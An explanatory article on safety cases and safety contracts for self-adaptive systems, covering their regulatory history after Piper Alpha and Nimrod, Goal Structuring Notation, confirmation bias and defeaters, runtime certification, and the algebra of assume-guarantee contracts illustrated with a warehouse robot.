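# Safety contracts and safety cases for autonomous and self-adaptive systems

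## What safety cases, safety contracts and self-adaptive systems are

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of offshore oil installations, railways and nuclear plants write safety cases, as do makers of cars and medical devices, mostly because a regulator or a standard requires it. A safety contract covers a single component. It pairs designers' assumptions about the component's surroundings with the guarantees that hold when those assumptions are true.

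Engineers devised safety cases and safety contracts for systems that do not change after certification. A self-adaptive system changes its own settings or structure during operation, in response to changes in itself or its environment, so it may come to differ from the system that an assessor approved. Since the late 2000s, researchers have looked for ways to produce some of the safety argument, or some of its evidence, during operation.

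### Hazards, risk and integrity levels

Safety engineers start from harm and work backwards. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the British Ministry of Defence standard also known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines harm as death, injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, and a hazard is a state of the system that may lead to an accident. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity.

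*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses the example of a robot that delivers parcels along city sidewalks. If the robot loses track of the sidewalk's edge while it is moving, that is a hazard. Whether an accident follows depends on the street. The robot may roll into traffic beside a busy road, but on a car-free square probably nothing happens. When a hazard coincides with a particular situation and a particular operating mode, car engineers call this a hazardous event. Because the outcome depends on the circumstances, nobody can settle whether a component is safe by looking at the component alone.

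A safety requirement is a requirement that, when met, contributes to the system's safety or to the evidence for it. It usually has two parts, a functional part and an integrity level. The functional part is what the system must or must not do, for example that the robot must stop when it can no longer find the edge. The integrity level is how rigorously engineers must implement and verify that function, and it rises with the risk. Road vehicles have automotive safety integrity levels under the standard ISO 26262, and other industries have their own scales.

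These grades are used in place of a failure rate that nobody can measure. The usual target for aircraft is no more than 10⁻⁹ occurrences of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) reproduces the calculation behind this figure. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the limit for each is a hundredth of 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹, per flight hour. For software, however, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, puts the limit of accurate prediction or measurement at about 10⁻³. Standards try to compensate by requiring more evidence at higher levels. It is unclear how much the extra evidence helps.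 Rushby cites a static analysis of avionics programs that found significant numbers of anomalies at both Level A, the most critical grade, and Level B, with no discernible difference in the rates.

A safe system can still carry some risk. Under the defence standard, that risk must be tolerable and so low that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Engineers can also lower the risk by restricting a system to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they design it and argue that it is safe. The delivery robot, for instance, might run only in fair weather and only on certain downtown streets where the sidewalks look alike. This restriction makes the robot less useful, and the streets can still change. Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some sidewalk edges bright red to mark no-stopping zones for cars. The robot may then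 fail to recognise an edge on streets where its makers argued that it was safe.

### Where safety cases came from

A safety case brings hazards, requirements and evidence together in one argument. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) quotes the defence standard's definition, under which the argument and its evidence must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a stated application in a stated environment. The ministry's more recent guidance, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), keeps this wording. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any property, such as reliability or security.

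Much certification is done without an explicit argument. Under DO-178B, the airborne software standard in force when Rushby wrote, developers followed prescribed processes and delivered specified test results, but the claims that this evidence was meant to establish stayed largely implicit. Rushby thought this approach was effective when each new system closely resembled the last, but an obstacle when a system was substantially different.

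The nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases*, a critical survey by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues. In Britain, the practice spread after accidents. Explosions and chemical releases at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976 led to regulations in 1984 that required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to submit safety cases. On 6 July 1988, an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men.

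Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted Occidental over some of them. But Cullen thought the inspection system did not scrutinise closely enough how the company managed safety. He made 106 recommendations, which the energy secretary described to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The principal one was that each operator should assess its own installation and present the result as a safety case. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. Most of the new rules would set goals and let operators decide how to meet them.

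The government put this into the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) explains that these went further than the 1984 rules, under which the regulator could press for improvements but did not formally accept or reject anything. The 1992 regulations made it unlawful to operate offshore without an accepted safety case, and an operator that departed from the procedures in its own safety case risked prosecution. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The regulations also bound the operator to a written description of one particular installation.

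Regulation established who writes a safety case and who accepts it, but not what a good argument looks like. Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, worked on that question in the 1990s. Kelly's 1999 doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, set out a systematic method based on Goal Structuring Notation, now the standard diagram language for safety arguments. In his lecture slides *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) observed that the industries behind these accidents were aware of safety and had standards, but that those standards often relied on prescriptive codes.

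### Self-adaptive systems and the MAPE loop

Diemert and Weber take their definition of a self-adaptive system from the software engineer Danny Weyns. Seen from outside, the system handles changes and uncertainties in its environment, in itself and in its goals with little or no human help. Inside, it has two parts. The controlled system performs the system's tasks and interacts with the environment. The controller observes both the controlled system and the environment, and adjusts the controlled system when necessary. Some authors call these parts the managed system and the managing system.

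Suppose the delivery robot has one profile for dry concrete and another for wet brick, and it starts to rain. The controller first monitors: it records the weather and how well the robot is finding the sidewalk's edge, and updates its model of the current state. It then analyses, comparing that state with its goals, which might include completing two deliveries per operating hour. If the robot is falling short, the controller draws up other configurations, each a combination of settings and active components. Next it plans by picking the best candidate and working out how to switch to it, perhaps by slowing the robot down first. Finally, it executes the plan on the controlled system, and the cycle begins again. The MAPE loop is named after these four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute). Many authors write MAPE-K, where K stands for the knowledge the steps share.

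Autonomy is different from self-adaptation. A robot that finds its own way to the customer with a single fixed profile is autonomous but not self-adaptive, because it cannot adjust how it works. An adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive but has very little autonomy. Self-adaptation still requires some autonomy, since a system that waits for a technician to choose its profile is not adapting itself. The distinction matters for a safety case because an assessor can examine the robot with one profile as a fixed system, however unpredictable the streets it travels.

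### Why conventional certification needs a fixed system

Certification is a judgement that putting a system into use does not pose an unacceptable risk. To reach it, engineers try to anticipate every circumstance that can arise as the system interacts with its environment, grouping similar ones to keep the number manageable, and to show that none is too dangerous. Rushby describes this as a design-time activity that assumes the system is fixed. Each hazard analysis, test and review covers one design, so if the design changes, some of that evidence may no longer apply. Under the conventional process, a modification is therefore a reason to certify the system again.

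Even after a safety case is written, the defence standard requires the contractor to assess the safety impact of every change, planned or unplanned, and to investigate any operating data that might refute the safety argument. People do this work through reports and committees, so it is slow. On a strict reading, a robot that switches profiles several times an hour would need a fresh assessment each time.

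Certifying every configuration in advance is sensible only when there are few of them, as with a robot that has three profiles. If each of *n* components has *m* possible settings, there are *m*ⁿ combinations, so ten components with four settings each give more than a million. A system that learns new settings after deployment has no complete list to certify. Where machines from different manufacturers connect in the field, there may be no single company that knows the whole system or is responsible for it.

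### Just-in-time certification

Rushby's 2007 paper is one of the first to propose doing part of certification during operation. It starts with a problem in aircraft computers, where one machine may host many functions and a configuration file sets how they divide its memory and processing time. Such a file can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it can disable many functions at once. Testing is very difficult because there are so many possible files, but if there were only one, a certifier could check it against the requirements. Rushby suggested automating that check and running it when the system loads or changes its configuration, so that it has to cover only the configuration the system is about to adopt.

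Only calculations can move in this way, and human judgement has to come earlier. Rushby gives the example of a non-critical program that must follow a fixed protocol when it uses a critical resource. Engineers could prove before deployment that the program always follows the protocol, or they could generate a monitor that blocks any access that breaks it. Where components meet for the first time in operation, each would publish a model of its behaviour and of what it needs to operate safely, and software would check the models against each other.

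Rushby argued that checks in operation could be more credible than checks at design time. A designer must think of every future state, whereas a check in operation need cover only the states that the system can reach from its current one, and perhaps only a short way ahead. That seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on the models being true, and a faulty component may publish a false one. Rushby suggests trusting only components whose certification covers their self-reporting, or using redundant sensors. If each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value, 2*f* + 1 sensors can yield a correct joint interval even when *f* of them are faulty. The paper is openly a manifesto and describes no working system. Rushby calls the cost of having software construct safe behaviour during operation "formidable".

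A year later Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, put the argument of a safety case into a formula:

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*

If the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, the design *S* provably meets the requirement *R*. Once engineers have written the assumptions down, software can monitor some of them during operation. Rushby expected violated assumptions to be the main source of failure in certified software. Some assumptions cannot be monitored, however. In August 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild manoeuvres after a sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure relied on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. Monitoring that assumption would not have been feasible, because detecting which components are faulty is often the hard part. Rushby proposed checks during operation to supplement the work before deployment,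 and explicitly not to replace it.

Researchers have developed the idea in two directions. The first is to check conditions between systems when they connect. A farmer may hitch a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another, and the baler can then steer and accelerate the tractor, although nobody has analysed the hazards of that pair. With conditional safety certificates, which Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp introduced, each machine carries a machine-readable statement of its guarantees and the conditions on which they depend. The second is to generate part of the evidence during operation. In ENTRUST, the method of Calinescu and colleagues, engineers prepare a partial assurance case before deployment, and software supplies the missing evidence whenever the controller selects a new configuration. In both approaches, people still devise the argument, because finding a sound one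 takes creativity and experience. The systems complete only the parts that depend on facts nobody could know beforehand, such as which tractor is connected, which sensor has failed or which configuration is selected.

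## How a safety argument is built and tested

### From hazards to safety requirements

The makers of a robot that carries shelves through a warehouse where people also walk have a good deal to do before they can write an argument that it will not hit anyone. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of work. System engineers set out what the system has to do. Safety engineers analyse this description for hazards and their risks, then derive safety goals and, from those, detailed safety requirements. The requirements constrain the design, for example by limiting how often a part may fail or by calling for a backup.

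For the robot, the main hazard is that it keeps moving towards a person in its path. It must therefore detect people and brake, and the makers need to work out how far ahead it must detect them. Suppose the robot travels at speed *v*, the brakes start to act a time *t* after detection, and they then slow the robot at a constant rate *a*. Meanwhile the person walks towards the robot at speed *u*. The robot needs a time *t* + *v*/*a* to stop, so the detection range *d* has to be at least

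*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

The robot covers *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) of the range, and the person covers the rest. For example, if the robot's speed *v* is 1.5 metres per second, the delay *t* is 0.3 seconds, the braking deceleration *a* is 1.5 metres per second squared and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the range is about 3.3 metres. The makers require detection at 4 metres, which leaves a margin of about 70 centimetres.

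Detection and braking also have to be independent, meaning that no single fault can disable both. For example, if the detection unit loses power, the brakes should come on automatically so that the robot doesn't keep driving without detection.

### Drawing the argument

Engineers originally wrote safety arguments as ordinary text. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) points out that such text is often ambiguous, that its cross-references interrupt the reasoning, and that engineers and assessors may understand it differently. Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to show the argument as a diagram instead. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines the diagram's elements. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises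 Tim Kelly's six-step method, which gives an order for adding them.

The makers start with the top claim: "The risk that the robot hits a person in Hall A is acceptably low." GSN calls a claim a goal and draws it as a rectangle containing a single statement. The claim names Hall A because the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends naming the conditions of use. "The robot is safe" would be too vague, since almost any machine is unsafe under some conditions.

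The next step is to explain the claim's terms by attaching context to it. One context element refers to the robot's design document, another defines acceptable risk, and a third describes Hall A, which has a dry, level concrete floor, steady lighting, and adult staff who walk rather than run.

The makers then choose a strategy, which explains how the sub-claims support the claim above them and appears in GSN as a parallelogram. They organise the argument around the functions that prevent a collision. This works only on the assumption that nobody steps into the robot's path less than 4 metres ahead. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported, and it goes in an oval marked A. An oval marked J holds a justification, which gives the reason for a claim or strategy. The makers use one to refer to their calculation of the detection range.

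The strategy leads to three sub-claims, each with its own evidence. In GSN, a solution is a reference to evidence and appears as a circle.

- The robot detects every person in its path at 4 metres or more. The evidence is a report on detection trials in Hall A, with people of different heights and in different clothes.
- After detecting someone, the robot stops within 1.2 metres and 1.3 seconds. The evidence is a set of stopping distances that the makers measured on the floor of Hall A with the heaviest permitted load.
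- No single fault disables both detection and braking. The evidence is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything below them, while a justification applies only to the element it is connected to.

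Software can check rules like these, for example by flagging a strategy that leads to evidence with no claim in between, which GSN forbids. But it cannot tell from the diagram whether the floor of Hall A is dry. The Safety-Critical Systems Club stresses that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. The diagram makes it easier for a reader to see what the argument depends on, and to object.

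### Which lines depend on the environment

Most of the robot's argument is about the warehouse as much as the robot.

| Line of the argument | Change that could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Context: Hall A has a dry, level floor and steady lighting | A roof leak, a new ramp, a broken lamp |
| Assumption: nobody steps out less than 4 metres ahead | A new rack that creates a blind corner |
| Sub-claim on detection | Dust, low sun through a door, unfamiliar work clothes |
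| Sub-claim on braking | Water, oil or a worn floor |
| Sub-claim on independence | Mostly a redesign of the robot, though a flood could damage both units at once |

Suppose a leak wets the floor and halves the braking rate to 0.75 metres per second squared. The required detection range then rises from 3.3 to about 5.6 metres, beyond the 4 metres the makers tested. The robot has not changed and the detection trial results still hold, but the argument no longer supports the top claim.

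If a safety argument depends on the floor being dry, a reader can find this weakness only if the makers have written the assumption down. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and John McDermid observe that many safety cases treat context as common knowledge and leave assumptions implicit. When something changes, engineers then have to work out for themselves which claims it affects.

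### Patterns and modules

Much of the robot's argument would also work for another vehicle in another hall. An argument pattern is a template that keeps the reusable wording and has placeholders for the rest. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with heating system software. Their top claim is that the system is safe at all times. The sub-claims cover its control function, its monitoring function and the independence of the two. Simulation, testing and formal proof provide the evidence. In the underlying pattern, curly brackets enclose the words that engineers must fill in, and a small triangle marks every element that contains such placeholders. A hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

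A pattern for the robot might begin "The risk that {vehicle} hits a person in {area} is acceptably low". Filling in the brackets is quick, but the new owner still has to run trials in the new area and check whether people there step out from behind racks. It is hard to say whether patterns save much work in practice. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues found very few reports of engineers reusing them, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

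Large arguments are easier to handle when engineers divide them into modules. If another company makes the robot's brakes, it can argue for their performance in its own module. The robot's makers then replace their sub-claim on braking with an away goal, which is a reference to a claim that another module supports. In *ACCESS*, Wei and colleagues see reuse as the main benefit, since the brake company could supply the same module to every customer. However, the two modules have to fit together, and the brake company may have tested under conditions that differ from the robot's, such as rougher concrete or a lighter load. GSN provides contract modules for recording how one module's claims meet another's needs.

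### The risk of confirmation bias

The robot's makers began with the conclusion they wanted and then collected reasons to believe it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of this approach, which she attacked in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Hawkins lists two further faults that Leveson finds in safety cases. Companies often write them after finishing the design, when changes are expensive and there is pressure to approve what exists. Companies may also treat the safety case as a document to deliver and not use it afterwards.

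GSN may encourage confirmation bias because people start the diagram with the conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

Some safety engineers doubt that safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. Leveson had suggested that a regulator who reads a safety argument starts to think like its writers instead of opposing them. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, in that case, the engineers who check civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment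 to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases, and saw no systematic difference in how the two groups of assessors approached it.

These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the bias may come less from the written argument than from having the maker supply the evidence, which is common to many kinds of certification. In *Safety Cases*, Habli and colleagues reject the premise that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible danger.

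### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a very hot duct. The design flaws behind the accident dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

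A safety case was supposed to find such flaws. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. A Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

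Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains why. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the hazard of a fire at the hot duct (H73). At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The Ministry of Defence's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

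That assumption is the kind of confirmation bias Leveson describes, but it does not explain everything. An unfinished hazard list that nobody reads is a management failure, and any method would probably have failed under the same management.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the people who flew and serviced the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He also listed a dozen faults of military safety cases in general. These safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Their writers were consultants who might never have seen the aircraft type and who ignored the effects of its age. Auditors checked whether the company had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was good. He had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned that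 readers take comfort from complexity.

In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. But he also judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, write them in-house with help from crews and mechanics, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* gives only half of his conclusion when it cites the inquiry as finding that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident.

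### Recording doubts

A new name will not change much unless the writers also look for reasons why they might be wrong. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work in the 1950s influenced GSN, included such reasons in his model of argument. As Hawkins explains, the model has a warrant, which is the reason the data support a claim, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would be false. Early GSN had the supporting parts of this model but no specific symbols for objections until the 2021 version of the standard added them.

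In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If a robot of the same type once failed to detect a man crouching by a pallet, this rebuts the sub-claim about detection. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If everyone in the detection trials was standing, the trials provide little evidence about people who crouch, although the robot may still detect them. Defeaters can also be challenged. If the makers run new trials with crouching people and the robot detects them all, this removes the doubt about the original trials.

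Hawkins proposes that writers look for defeaters after each layer of the argument, while they can still change the design. He uses the example of an insulin pump whose safety argument covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

- The pump that leaves the factory may differ from the design document. The makers add a separate argument about how they wrote and checked the document.
- A user may modify the pump. The makers reject this doubt, because their tests show that the pump is tamper-proof.
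- A user may not follow the instructions. The makers add an argument about training and audits, although some of its evidence will exist only when the pump is in use.
- The list of hazards may be incomplete. The makers argue that they searched for hazards thoroughly, and they set up a way for users to report new ones.
- Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions. This hazard is not on the list, so the makers add it, together with a new claim that they will have to support.

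Hawkins recommends recording these exchanges separately from the main diagram, so that later readers can see which doubts the makers considered. He also keeps arguments about trust in the evidence apart from the main argument, because safety cases that mix them tend to ramble and readers lose track of what prevents each hazard.

People can record only the doubts they think of, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that readers find it harder to notice what is missing from an argument than to criticise what is there. Hawkins's pump is a simplified example that he constructed himself, and he leaves tests by independent developers to future work.

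### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, set out eliminative argumentation in 2015. Engineers using this method list the reasons why a claim might be false, why the evidence might be unsound and why the evidence might not support the claim, then try to eliminate each of these doubts. Confidence grows as doubts are eliminated, so a tenth successful trial adds nothing unless it addresses a doubt that the first nine left open. For the robot, ten more trials with standing people would be worth less than one with a crouching person. The result still depends on how good the list is, because a team that thinks of only three doubts can eliminate them all and feel certain even if it has missed others.

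Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter approach, Assurance 2.0, in 2020. Safety arguments are usually inductive, so the sub-claims make the top claim probable without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the reasoning steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Writers build the argument from a small set of standard steps and justify each one with a further claim. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and may stop only when no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

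Applying this to the robot would force its makers to state exactly why detection, braking and independence are enough to prevent a collision. They would soon notice that someone running at 3 metres per second covers 3.9 metres while the robot is stopping, which makes the 4-metre range too short. They could slow the robot down, improve the sensor, or make "nobody runs in Hall A" an explicit claim and find evidence for it, since reasoning alone cannot establish whether it is true.

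### Independent review

Independent reviewers may notice what the writers of a safety argument missed. Hawkins expects them to find unstated assumptions and bring in outside evidence, such as accidents with similar equipment. They can be auditors, customers, regulators, or people from the same company who took no part in the work. He recommends reviews at several stages of development because a flaw found at the end is expensive to fix.

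The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The reviewer has to read the reports, know the subject well enough to challenge them, and be willing to withhold approval. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave passed on Kelly's warning that projects often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can criticise one. He also recalled a former railway inspector's evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, published in 2001. The inspector said that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

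### Do safety cases make systems safer?

In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli and two colleagues, all of whom work on safety cases, reviewed the research and found very little that tests whether safety cases are worth their cost. They cite no study that compares accident rates under safety cases with those under another form of regulation, so there is no figure for how many accidents safety cases prevent. They consider this lack of evidence a threat to the field's legitimacy.

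In a study NASA published in 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill collected seven claims that supporters make for assurance cases, including that these cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer. Their evidence came from published literature and interviews with people who use assurance cases. Many practitioners were positive, but they were reporting on their own work, and little of the literature was systematic. Other publications describe successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, without showing that the safety case caused the success.

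Methods for improving safety cases also tend to lack strong evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that the techniques' inventors usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of an experiment or a historical comparison. Even practitioners' views were poorly known when *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) studied them.

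Safety cases are hard to evaluate, partly because serious accidents are rare and companies seldom publish their safety cases. Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would avoid some of these problems. It would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed list of hazards, and the documents that the airborne software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to assess engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety incidents caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar wheel-braking software, but might reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot.

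Nobody has an obvious reason to pay for such a study, because it would mean repeating expensive safety work. Habli and colleagues therefore think it is more practical to observe safety case work as it normally happens in industry. Observing it could also show how much of the benefit of safety cases comes from prompting engineers to understand their system better.

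## How safety contracts join components into a safe system

The makers of the warehouse robot may buy its sensors from one company and its brakes from another. Neither supplier knows the hall where the robot will work, and the makers may not know how the parts work inside. The makers still have to argue that the assembled robot stops before it hits anyone. If each supplier provides a contract, they can check whether the parts fit together before they build the robot.

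Contracts began in programming, where Bertrand Meyer popularised "design by contract", in which programmers write down what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. Car and aircraft companies have a similar need to specify the subsystems they buy. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) reproduce industry figures from 2008 in which integration and testing was the most often delayed part of automotive projects, at 63%. They write that one recurrent cause is that suppliers receive incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, omitting, for instance, failure rates or interference through shared resources.

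### When a component satisfies a contract

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, set out the mathematics. They describe behaviour as a set of runs. A run is one complete history of everything that matters to the component, such as the robot's speed, the grip of the floor and the position of every person over a whole shift. A contract is a pair

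*C* = (*A*, *G*)

where *A* is the set of runs in which the assumptions hold and *G* is the set in which the guarantees hold. If *M* is the set of runs that the component allows, the component satisfies the contract when

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

In words, whenever the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold too. When the assumptions fail, the component may do anything. An equivalent condition is *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of runs outside *A*. Benveniste and his co-authors usually replace *G* with the larger set *G* ∪ ¬*A* and call the result the canonical form. This doesn't change which components satisfy the contract, but it simplifies the formula for joining two contracts.

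A contract also divides responsibility. In *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, Westman and Nyberg (2017) state one set of conditions for the component and another for its environment. The brake supplier is responsible for the guarantee, but whoever installs the brakes has to make sure the assumptions are true.

### Replacing a component

Suppose the brake supplier stops making its unit and offers a new one. The old contract was (*A*, *G*) and the new one is (*A*′, *G*′). The new contract refines the old one if

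*A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*

The new unit must work in every condition in which the old one worked, and its supplier must guarantee at least as much. A weaker assumption holds in more runs and a stronger guarantee holds in fewer, so the set *A*′ is larger than *A* and *G*′ is smaller than *G*. Benveniste and colleagues call this relation dominance.

For example, the old unit may stop the robot within 2 metres with loads of up to 200 kilograms, and the new one within 1.8 metres with loads of up to 250. The makers can then exchange the units without redoing the rest of the argument, because any component that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one:

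*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *M* ∩ *A*′ ⊆ *G*′ ⊆ *G*

A unit that stops within 1 metre but only handles loads up to 150 kilograms does not refine the old contract, even though its brakes are better. Before using it, the makers would have to show that the robot never carries more than 150 kilograms.

### Joining two components

Take two contracts in canonical form, (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂). The contract of the two components together has

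*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂
*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

When two components are joined, the combined system provides the guarantees of both. Its assumptions are less obvious, because each component is part of the other's environment and may already guarantee some of what the other assumes.

The designers of the robot's sensor unit assume steady lighting and guarantee that the unit detects a person at 3 metres or more. The designers of the drive unit, which includes the brakes, assume a dry floor and detection at 3 metres or more, and guarantee that the robot stops in time. The sensor unit's guarantee meets the drive unit's detection assumption, so the only remaining assumptions are that the hall has steady lighting and a dry floor.

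The formula gives the same answer. In any run with steady lighting and a dry floor, if the sensor unit detects the person at 3 metres, all the assumptions hold and the run lies in *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂. If the unit fails to detect the person at that distance, it has broken its guarantee and the run lies in ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂). A run of this second kind cannot happen while both units satisfy their contracts, so the hall need not prevent it.

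The formula also reveals circular reasoning. Suppose the sensor unit gives steady readings only if the robot drives smoothly, and the drive unit drives smoothly only if the readings are steady. A run in which the readings are jumpy and the robot jerks breaks neither contract, because neither unit gets the conditions its contract assumes. That run lies outside *A*, so the makers need another reason why it cannot happen.

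If two components each satisfy their own contract, the pair satisfies the joint contract. Two suppliers can therefore work separately, knowing only the contracts. If this approach fails, the mathematics is unlikely to be the cause. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) presents a computer-checked theory of this kind.

### The robot on a wet floor

The drive unit's guarantee depends on the robot's stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), as in the makers' earlier calculation. This example uses a faster robot and, for simplicity, assumes the person stands still.

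At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, it covers 1 metre before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking. It stops in 2 metres, within the 3 metres at which the sensor unit detects people.

On a wet floor, braking falls to 0.8 metres per second squared.

| Floor | Speed (m/s) | Reaction distance (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) | Within 3 m? |
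|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Wet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Wet | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.025 | 2.925 | Yes |

At full speed the robot now needs half a metre more than it has, so the guarantee no longer holds. Limiting the speed to 1.8 metres per second restores it, with about 7 centimetres to spare. The highest speed at which it holds is 1.83 metres per second.

A speed limit for wet floors helps only if the robot can detect that the floor is wet, so contracts must be checked during operation. The makers could instead limit the robot to 1.8 metres per second at all times. It would then be a tenth slower on dry floors but would not need a moisture sensor.

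### What makes a contract a safety contract

The algebra is not specific to safety, and the same formulas would work for a contract about battery life. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, call a contract a safety contract if engineers can trace its guarantee to a hazard. Their example is software that estimates how much fuel a truck has left. The software has no mass or energy and cannot hurt anyone by itself. But if it overestimates the fuel, the driver may run out, and some large vehicles are hard to control without engine power. The same software in a stationary generator might not affect safety, so engineers must know the system before they can tell whether a contract is a safety contract.

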